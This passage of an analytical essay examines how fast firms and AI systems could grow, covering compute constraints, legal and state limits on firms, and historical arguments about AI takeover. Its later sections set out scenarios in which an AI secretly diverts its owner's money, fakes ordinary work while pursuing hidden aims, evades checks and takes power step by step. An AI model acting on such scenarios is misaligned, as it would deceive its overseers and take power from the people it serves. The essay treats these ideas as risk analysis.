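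Anthropic had the opposite problem in the first quarter of 2026. It had planned for 10x growth a year, but Amodei said that revenue more than tripled in three months, a pace of about 80x a year. He was probably comparing run rates, which rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early May. Booked revenue grew at a pace of about 29x a year, still far above the plan. Customers hit usage limits and outages, and some business clients moved to competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

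Amodei told Bloomberg that planning for 80x growth would have been irrational, because 10x growth would then have left Anthropic with eight times the capacity it needed. He thought a company with strong demand could find more computers within a month or two. On 6 May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with 220,000 Nvidia chips. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Infrastructure Crisis* (2026) points out that the owner, SpaceX, also runs a competing AI lab.

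The shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers accounted for only $2.4 billion of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could have sold more by shifting computing capacity from research to customers, but its next model would probably have been worse.

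From early 2025 to mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its spending on computing. Tom's Hardware reports that each dollar spent on computing brought in $0.40 of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew about 30-fold in that time, so computing costs grew about sixfold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third-quarter computing bill at nearly $10 billion, which lowers revenue to about $1.70 per dollar. If the ratio stops rising, revenue can grow no faster than spending on computing.

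A sensible company may order less computing than its expected sales require because it fears bankruptcy. In Amodei's simplified figures, $100 billion of computing, half of it for research, supports $150 billion of revenue. For example, a company with $10 billion in reserve might face a 75% chance that customers will want $90 billion of its services next year and a 25% chance that they will want only $30 billion.

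| Computing ordered | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $40 billion | $20 billion | −$10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| $60 billion | $30 billion | −$30 billion | $15 billion |

The largest order has the highest expected profit, but low demand would cost the company three times its reserve. If it took that risk every year, it would have only a 24% chance of lasting five years. It can safely order at most $40 billion, which limits its sales to $60 billion even when customers want $90 billion. Kelly's gambler also holds back part of her money to avoid ruin.

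Anthropic seems to act this way. Amodei said it tries to "err on the low side" and buy extra capacity when it needs it (Asianet Newsable, *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*). About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027 (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). That is less than its October run rate of $81 billion. The trillion-dollar order would have been 100 times its run rate at the start of the year.

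Other companies may be less careful, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, and lenders and suppliers bear part of any further loss. Patel argued that Anthropic would fall behind a competitor that bought $1 trillion of computing a year. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. If several companies gamble like this, the fastest-growing company on record may be the one whose gamble happened to pay off.

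An AI that could forecast demand accurately would gain most at this stage. In the example, a company that always knew next year's demand could order $60 billion before a year of high demand and $20 billion before a year of low demand. Its expected profit would be $25 billion, twice that of the cautious company, with no risk of bankruptcy. Real forecasts would be less certain, since demand in 18 months depends partly on products that competitors have not yet finished. A persuasive AI might also find customers for idle computers, or talk lenders into covering a bad year.

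Neither skill would shorten the time it takes to build a data centre. According to The Information, Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Financing and building it can take years. Amodei estimated that the industry would add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and about three times as much each following year. He told Patel that nobody could buy $10 trillion of computing for 2027, because that much would not exist.

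Factories that make the most advanced chips are concentrated in Taiwan, and efforts to build enough of them elsewhere are at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Chip production grows by roughly 45% a year and energy capacity by roughly 15%, according to a Stanford course page. AI data centres can grow faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips and electricity, and that share can't rise for ever. Data centres also need grid connections. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

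These physical limits would matter less to a single AI system that was still small. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is outside the leading labs, so a system with a more profitable use for it could outbid the current users. It would have to wait for new factories and power stations only once it needed a large share of the world's computers. Long before then, it could be held back by customers who were slow to buy what it offered and competitors who quickly copied it.

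## Legal and state limits

Like customers and competitors, the state affects how fast a company grows. Its laws both speed growth up and slow it down.

### How law helps a firm grow

Courts enforce contracts, so a company can order from a supplier it has never dealt with, and a supplier can ship before it is paid. A company is also a legal person, so it can own property, open a bank account, borrow and sue in its own name, and it carries on when its founders leave. In Delaware, where many American companies register, founders can set up a company within a day.

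Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose someone with $1 million invests $10,000 in each of ten companies. If she were liable for their debts, a single company that collapsed owing $2 million could take everything she has, so she would have to watch all ten closely. With limited liability she can lose at most $100,000, so she can leave the companies to their managers. Without this protection, Anthropic could hardly have raised $141 billion from outsiders. The illegal firms Reuter studied had none of these advantages, which is much of why they stayed small.

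### How law holds a firm back

A business that needs a licence can grow only as fast as officials issue licences. American payment companies need one from nearly every state. Some companies start without permission and negotiate later. Uber did this in many cities, and by the time officials acted, it had passengers and drivers who would defend it. New York's mayor dropped a plan to cap ride-hailing cars in 2015 after Uber campaigned against it. By the time the city passed a cap in August 2018, the number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000.

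Disclosure rules make it harder to build a large stake in a company quietly. In the United States, anyone who buys more than 5% of a listed company and may want to influence it must disclose the stake publicly, now within five business days. Elon Musk passed 5% of Twitter in March 2022 and announced his stake 11 days after the deadline, and the share price jumped by 27%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him almost three years later, alleging that the delay had saved him at least $150 million. An AI trader trying to control companies would face this rule, but one that held small positions for a few days, as Medallion does, would rarely reach 5% of any company.

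Competition law can block mergers and stop a dominant company from shutting rivals out. American law does not forbid a monopoly won with a better product, so an AI with a large enough advantage could lawfully take a whole market. Courts can also seize the proceeds of crime and send the people responsible to prison.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company in Ohio in January 1870, with capital of $1 million. Two years later they joined a secret scheme in which railways would give them rebates and pay them for oil that their rivals shipped. Oil producers found out and protested, and Pennsylvania cancelled the scheme's charter within weeks. But by then Rockefeller had bought 22 of his 26 Cleveland competitors, many of whom feared the scheme, and he kept their businesses. By about 1880 Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American refining.

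In 1882 the owners of Standard Oil put their companies into a trust valued at $70 million, up from $1 million in 1870. The value had doubled about every two years, although much of the growth came from buying other firms. Ohio sued in 1890 and two years later won a court order for the Ohio company to leave the trust. The owners kept control through shared directors. In 1899 they moved the business into a New Jersey company because that state had changed its law to let one company own others.

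The federal government had passed its own competition law, the Sherman Act, in 1890, but it did not sue to break up Standard Oil until November 1906. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up in May 1911, when the company was 41 years old, and it split into 34 companies. By then Standard Oil's share of refining had already fallen to about two-thirds, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere brought in competitors. Rockefeller kept his shares in every successor company, and he ended up richer as their prices rose.

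### Ant Group

Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group much faster. Ant runs the payment app Alipay, and in 2020 it also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, which would have raised a record sum of at least $34 billion and valued the company at more than $300 billion. In a speech on 24 October, its controlling shareholder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticised their regulators. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules for online lending. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong one.

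The draft rules would have made online lenders supply at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans and had put up about 2% of the money itself. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant's share would have risen from 43 billion yuan to 645 billion, or about $96 billion, nearly three times what it hoped to raise in the listing. The regulators had a serious financial reason to act, but they had approved the listing only weeks earlier, which suggests that the speech mattered too.

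Ant's revenue had been doubling about every 27 months when regulators stopped its share sale, ten days after Ma's speech. The company had to reorganise under closer supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and six months later the authorities fined Ant about $1 billion. Ant then bought back shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than in 2020.

### The Anthropic designation

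In 2026 the US government turned against Anthropic, a much faster-growing company. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

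The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute came to a head within three days. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and several cut off access that day. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement.

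Hegseth's order threatened much more than Anthropic's sales to the government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, and they also provide Anthropic with computing power and customers. If they had obeyed the order as written, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power within weeks.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down its models once they were running on the department's systems.

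In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the government's wartime needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

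The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The law in the San Francisco case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority in Washington therefore did not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required it too. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. That evidence looks weak, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had since resolved the problem.

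The courts also disagreed about motive and procedure. The majority in Washington found that failed contract talks, not Anthropic's public statements, led to the designation. It excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because the Iran war began within days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm considers this hard to reconcile with the government's continued use of Claude.

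On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government asked it to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court decides, the narrower designation stays in force, so the Defense Department can order its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. Lin's injunction meanwhile blocks the government-wide ban.

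Anthropic's growth hardly seems to have suffered. More than 100 worried business customers contacted it in the first weeks, and the company told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Yet its revenue grew 2.4x in the second quarter, the fastest growth of any quarter in the previous table. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers pay at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. A loss of $5 billion would be about a tenth of the year's likely revenue, or less than a month's growth even at the third quarter's slower pace. But this is not a fair test of what the state could do, because the injunction suspended the most damaging measures after four weeks.

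### When growth is faster than enforcement

The table compares the time each state took with the speed of the firm or scheme. Each state's time runs from the authorities' first prominent public step to their decisive one.

| Case | Doubling time | First public step | Decisive step | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | about 2 years (1870–82) | Ohio's lawsuit, May 1890 | Supreme Court ruling, May 1911 | 21 years |
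| Silk Road | 4–5 months | Two senators' call to close it, June 2011 | Closure, October 2013 | 28 months |
| FTX | 3.5 months (founder's fortune) | No major step before it failed | Founder's arrest, December 2022 | One month after bankruptcy |
| Ant Group | 27 months | Summons to Jack Ma, 2 November 2020 | Listing suspended, 3 November 2020 | 1 day |
| Anthropic | 2.5 months (early 2026) | Ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | Government-wide ban, 27 February 2026 | 3 days |

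The effect of a delay depends on how many times the firm can double during it. Silk Road could double about six times in 28 months, a 64-fold increase. At its early pace, Standard Oil could have doubled about ten times in its 21 years, but it had grown much more slowly since the 1880s.

Competition cases have not become much faster. The federal case against Standard Oil took four and a half years. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025, almost five years later. In that time, the yearly revenue of Google's parent company grew from $183 billion to over $400 billion. The judge refused to make Google sell its browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with its search engine during the case.

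A company with annual sales of $10 million that doubled every 5.4 months, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter, would reach $10 billion in four and a half years. A $5 million fine would fall from half a year's sales to about four hours' worth. Fast growth therefore weakens any penalty based on the size of the firm when it broke the law. It also gives the firm more customers who would object if it closed, and more money for lawyers.

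Size also attracts attention, and the state can seize the money later if it is still within reach. Silk Road evaded the police for more than two years, but its founder lost his bitcoins. Victims are often worse off than the state, because a conviction comes after the harm.

### Why emergency powers work in days

An ordinary case against a firm concerns its past conduct. Officials must gather evidence that the firm broke a rule, give it notice and persuade a court, and the firm can usually carry on in the meantime. The US Federal Trade Commission took this route with Anthropic in October 2026, when it sent the company a formal demand for information about consumer protection, privacy and safety, as Franzen reports. Such a demand can start years of work.

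Emergency powers let officials act on a risk before it materialises, and courts review the decision afterwards. Judges also tend to defer to governments on national security. In Washington, the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, not whether it was right.

How fast a state can stop a firm also depends on whether the firm needs something the state already controls. China's regulators could stop Ant's share sale without seizing anything, because the sale needed an exchange. American agencies stopped using Claude. A company that needs no licence, listing, government customer or bank would be much harder to stop in three days, but few large companies are in that position.

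Acting first makes mistakes more likely, as Lin's ruling suggests. A government may also need the company it is punishing. The day after the formal designation, a senior defence official wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The government has still kept using these powers. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes the government's restrictions on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as the latest sign that supply-chain law is becoming an important tool.

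### An AI has no legal personality

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. It can't own money, sign a contract, sue or hold shares, so a person or a company must do these things for it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. A US appeals court decided in 2022 that only a human can be named as an inventor on a patent. If an AI invented something with no human contribution, its owner couldn't get a US patent, and competitors could copy the invention as soon as they understood it.

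Lack of legal status is a small obstacle for an AI that works for a company, because the company already has bank accounts, contracts and limited liability, and it owns what the AI earns. An AI acting for itself would have to rely on a person who could steal the money, and it could not sue that person. The authorities could also arrest the person or freeze the account.

Software that holds cryptocurrency might avoid both problems. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mixed users' coins to hide where they came from. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that some of the programs were not property, because nobody could own, control or change them, and so were beyond the Treasury's sanctions power. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. Prosecutors still charged people involved, and in August 2025 a jury convicted a co-founder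 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. An AI could hold coins this way, but it would need someone with legal standing to rent an office or buy a factory.

### A company with no human members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to give software most of the powers of a legal person without changing the law. One person would form an LLC, or limited liability company, an American type of firm whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. That person would sign an operating agreement saying that the company must do whatever the software decides and that it continues without members. The person would then resign, leaving the software in control of a company that could still own property, make contracts and sue.

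An LLC may not survive long after its last member leaves, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can replace. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never meant to allow a permanent company without members, and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes that way. No court appears to have decided the question.

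Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, thought in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the method would probably work. He objected to it because criminals could use such companies, and prison or the loss of a reputation would not deter software. He also doubted that states would close the legal gap, because they compete for registration fees. If one state banned memberless companies, founders could register in another.

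Banks would be a practical barrier even if the courts accepted the idea. Since 2018, American banks have generally had to identify at least one person who controls a company before opening an account for it. Someone could take that role for a fee, but police would then have a person to question. Nor would this arrangement protect the company from the measures used against Anthropic, since a government can cut off a firm no matter who owns it.

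### When an agent's acts bind its owner

Most AI systems that do business in the near future will probably act for ordinary companies, which raises the question of who is bound by what the systems agree to. Anthropic warns in its listing prospectus that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it, Franzen reports. Anthropic also questions whether contracts that limit liability will hold up, and says that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents. The company has a reason to list every danger, because investors can sue over omitted risks, but the legal uncertainty is real.

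Some of the law is clear. Nearly every American state has adopted a model statute from 1999 under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for advice in February 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had given the wrong rules for a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

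Contracts that involve mistakes are harder to judge. In 2017 a trading program on a Singapore exchange sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The judges considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and found that he had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake. That test suits a program with fixed rules, but it gives little guidance for a model that negotiates in its own words, because its developers can't predict each bargain it will offer. If the shopkeeping agent Claudius had signed its illegal onion contract, Anthropic might have had to argue about what the company had authorised.

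New laws deal with harm more than with contracts. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming the AI caused the harm autonomously. New European rules make producers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Neither settles when an agent has authority to make a deal.

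Until courts settle it, a cautious company will have people approve an agent's larger contracts. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can approve 48 in an eight-hour day, so an agent that negotiated 1,000 a day would need 21 reviewers. The company could let the agent sign contracts alone up to a fixed sum, as it would with a junior employee. The agent could then make small deals at its own speed, but its largest deals would still wait for approval.

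## Whether the historical record limits an AI

People who doubt that an AI could quickly become rich or powerful often appeal to history. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that history makes it very unlikely that one AI will suddenly improve itself until it can overpower everyone. He argues that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and that they improve only slowly. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson still expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually, so his dispute with people who fear a sudden takeover is about speed.

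The argument from history has four steps:

1. Even the strongest advantages took years to make anyone dominant.
2. Frictions set that pace, so more skill would not have helped much.
3. An AI would face the same frictions.
4. An AI's rise would therefore take years, and people would notice it in time to respond.

Each claim sounds likely, but the argument needs all four to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would be only 41% sure that all four are true. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

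### How long dominance took

Most of the fast rises took a long time by the standards of software. Standard Oil took about ten years to control American refining, and Medallion took 22 to reach $10 billion. The conquests of Mexico and Peru were the quickest, but the Spaniards still needed about a year to take the Inca capital, more than two to take the Aztec one, and much longer to control the countryside.

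These speeds are poor limits because people keep exceeding them. Apple became the first American company worth $1 trillion in 2018, 42 years after its founding. Google took 21 years and Facebook 17. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed in November 2026. A limit based on Apple's time in 2018 would have been wrong by a factor of more than seven within a decade. The times have shortened partly because investors now pay much more for expected growth, and Anthropic also had $141 billion of other people's money to spend.

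### Years to $1 trillion

The table gives the time needed to reach $1 trillion from three starting sums. In the last column, the money doubles every three months up to $1 billion, every six months up to $100 billion, and every year after that.

| Starting sum | Doublings needed | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 19.9 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years | 9.1 years |
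| $100 million | 13.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 7.5 years |
| $10 billion | 6.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 5.0 years |

Anthropic's revenue doubled about every three months in the year to mid-2026, but nobody has kept up that pace for five years. Growth gets harder near the end. A fortune that doubles every three months is worth $62.5 billion a year before it reaches $1 trillion, so its owner must make more than $900 billion in the last year. By comparison, Medallion made a little over $100 billion in 31 years. The slowing column is more realistic but still generous, because it assumes that money grows 4x a year between $10 billion and $100 billion, while the typical company on Epoch AI's list grew its revenue 1.3x a year over that range.

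The starting sum depends on who is using the AI. A single person with an AI trader might begin with $1 million, and a new company built around an AI could raise $100 million from investors. A large developer could give an AI $10 billion without much difficulty, since Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

An AI acting against its owners would start with much less, because its developer's money is not its own. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on weaknesses in the usual arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, argues that the proceeds of an AI's work would probably go to its owners. An AI that earned billions for a company might have nothing to spend for its own purposes unless it could secretly divert some of the money.

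Even $1 trillion is far from dominance. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Reaching that from $1 trillion would take between eight and nine more doublings.

### Whether more skill would have helped

An AI Impacts essay gives the best reason to think that skill alone brings little power. It compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from knowledge accumulated over generations and from large-scale cooperation. Modern geniuses live much like everyone else. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even though it hired the brilliant mathematician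 John von Neumann.

Critics of AI takeover scenarios make a similar case about research. The world has many more scientists than it had 70 years ago, but economic growth hasn't obviously increased. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that it depended on earlier results. AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind, learned to beat the best Go programs in a few days by playing against itself, but a scientist can't learn how a drug affects the body that way. New weapons also need factories and testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from its first design to large-scale production.

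It is hard to infer an AI's limits from this record because nobody in it was very much more skilled than everyone else. When skill varies little, it can't explain much of the variation in results. Height hardly predicts who scores most in a professional basketball league because nearly all the players are tall, but it would matter a great deal in a game against children.

If a person's success were the sum of skill and circumstances, and circumstances had three times the standard deviation of skill, skill would explain only a tenth of the variance in success. A historian would reasonably conclude that skill hardly matters. Yet an AI whose skill was 20 standard deviations above the average would beat nearly everyone, however lucky they were. If success depended instead on whichever was scarcer, skill or opportunity, the same AI might do no better than a competent person.

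Greater skill would loosen some historical limits but not others. A trader with twice the edge can earn eight times the profit, but extra skill would not have shortened the FDA's 15-day notice period. Persuasion lies somewhere between the two. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made medical staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour. The death rate on his ward fell from more than 10% to about 2% within months, but most doctors rejected the idea for decades. A more persuasive doctor might have convinced them sooner and saved many more lives.

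Long development times also include ordinary delay, as they did in most of the oil and gas projects. The first atomic bomb took only about three years once the American government made it a priority. The F-35's 15 years are therefore weak evidence about how fast a skilled and determined organisation could build something new.

### Whether one project could outpace the world

In 2014, Hanson objected to Bostrom's scenario in which a single project's AI begins to improve itself and might then overtake the rest of humanity within days or months. Hanson asked how a small project could improve software faster than everyone else in the world combined. He thought of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, so a much better mind would need thousands of improvements, too many for one team. He compared this to industry, which needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though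 someone in the year 1000 who heard it was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging "an industry" and threatening the town with it.

Part of Hanson's argument looks weaker now. He thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, and he had never seen a choice of design make a huge difference to an AI system. Models built on one general design can now write, program and reason. But competitors have matched each new model within months, which fits his view that improvements spread.

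Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain such an advantage without out-inventing the rest of the world. He assumed a "soft takeoff", in which progress speeds up gradually across many projects, like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Each project can use every published idea plus any it keeps to itself, so the project with the most unpublished ideas has the most ideas to use.

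He also argued that a modest lead could be enough. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years one country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of a few months would be. He gave at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would put one project in that position.

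In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose 100 equal projects each make 10 discoveries a year, and only the leader keeps its discoveries secret. After a year, the leader knows 10 things that the others don't, but the others publish 990 discoveries a year between them, so they could make up the difference in under four days. The lead measured in time also shrinks whenever everyone speeds up, unless the stock of secrets grows just as fast.

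A larger project would gain a much longer lead. If it made 30% of all discoveries, its lead would equal about five months of everyone else's work after one year and about 15 months after three. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive lead. But if the others' pace then rose tenfold, the five-month lead would shrink to about two weeks. The lead also depends on how quickly discoveries leak. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology in the country, although a single company has fewer people to watch than a national economy.

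### Copies and trade

An AI could escape some frictions by being copied. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argued that the copies could be dangerous if they worked together against people, even if they were no cleverer than people. His estimate assumes that training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, which is less true of recent models that reason at length before they answer. The copies would also need money, machines and physical help, which could come only from people or existing factories.

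Getting these things by trade makes the AI's partners richer too. Say an AI company starts with 1 unit of wealth and the rest of the world with 100, and they split all the gains from trade equally. By the time each side has gained 1,000, the company has 1,001 and the rest of the world 1,100. The company grows much faster at first, but its share of the total can only approach half. If it had kept three-quarters of the same gains, it would own about 71%. Whether trade can make one firm dominant therefore depends on its bargaining power, which competing AI companies would weaken.

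Tesla shows the same limit on a smaller scale. Its revenue grew by about 50% a year for a decade because it began with a tiny share of the car market. A company that refused to trade would avoid enriching anyone else, but it would have to make everything itself.

Forethought examines whether a whole country could escape this limit. Ordinary growth keeps countries' relative sizes the same, because they all grow by similar percentages. AI that could do all work, physical work included, might change that. More output would pay for more AI workers, which would produce still more output, so a larger economy would grow by a larger percentage. The essay uses this formula:

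output after *t* years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

The constant k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With k at 0.001, a country with an output of 60 initially grows 6% a year and one with an output of 40 grows 4%. After 15 years their outputs are 600 and 100, so the larger country's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula gives the larger country infinite output in under 17 years, so it can describe growth only until physical limits take over.

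Countries that trade freely grow together, so a country with 25% of the world economy, roughly the American share, would lose to the other 75% if it cut them off. Forethought concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can safely do this. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise from an AI lead might take the United States alone to about 70%.

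Copying is the bigger obstacle, because other countries can catch up by using technology that the leader invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services to foreign factories, since most of the world's workers and machines are abroad. German workers, for example, might build new robots in Germany by following instructions from an American AI. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would make one.

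A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. AI systems would do the secret work, leaving no human experts for spies to recruit. That might stop leaks from inside the laboratory, but a buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

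A single company would have a harder time. Forethought supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI and already owns $1 trillion of physical capital. To own more than everyone else before a rival caught up nine months later, it would have to double that capital every month. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, so the same growth would take nearly nine years. It later decided that faster growth was more plausible, because the AI might have improved itself a great deal before the industrial expansion began. The calculation also leaves out any attempt by a government to stop the company.

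### Whether people would notice in time

Someone who publicly turned $10 billion into $1 trillion would attract attention long before reaching $1 trillion. At the fastest rate in the table, the fortune would reach $160 billion after one year. The argument from history is strongest for public fortunes, because wealth on that scale appears in company accounts, share registers and tax records.

An AI working inside a large developer might not need to acquire wealth publicly. If it did much of the company's research, it would have access to billions of dollars of equipment without owning any. Karnofsky suggests that such systems could fake ordinary work while pursuing other aims. The company's engineers could check whether the work produced accounted for the computing power used, but they might rely on the same AI to do the checking.

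Power might also come before wealth, as it did for Cortés. Kokotajlo imagines a company, already controlled by its AI systems, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than by force. Paul Christiano accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large institutions. Many also try and fail, as Bankman-Fried did with his donations.

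*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, models an AI that starts with no power. Everyone is ranked by strength, and a stronger party can take everything a weaker one owns. Becoming stronger requires resources, so the AI must take from the weakest first and use what it gains to become strong enough to take from the next.

Whether an AI can overpower every group, starting with the weakest, depends on how quickly the cost rises. Suppose there are ten groups of people with $10 million each, and the total cost of being strong enough to overpower a group is $1 million times the square of its rank, counting up from the weakest. The AI gets the weakest group's money free. After eight groups it has taken $80 million, but being strong enough to take the ninth costs $81 million, so it has to stop. If it only wants to have as much money left over as possible,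 it will stop after five, because taking the sixth would cost another $11 million and bring in $10 million. If the cost rose slowly enough, it would take everything.

Gans then gives a reason why an AI might not seek power even when it could. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. An AI built to make paperclips would then face the same control problem that people face with AI. A specialist strong enough to seize the world's resources could keep them, so the paperclip maker would be better off never switching it on.

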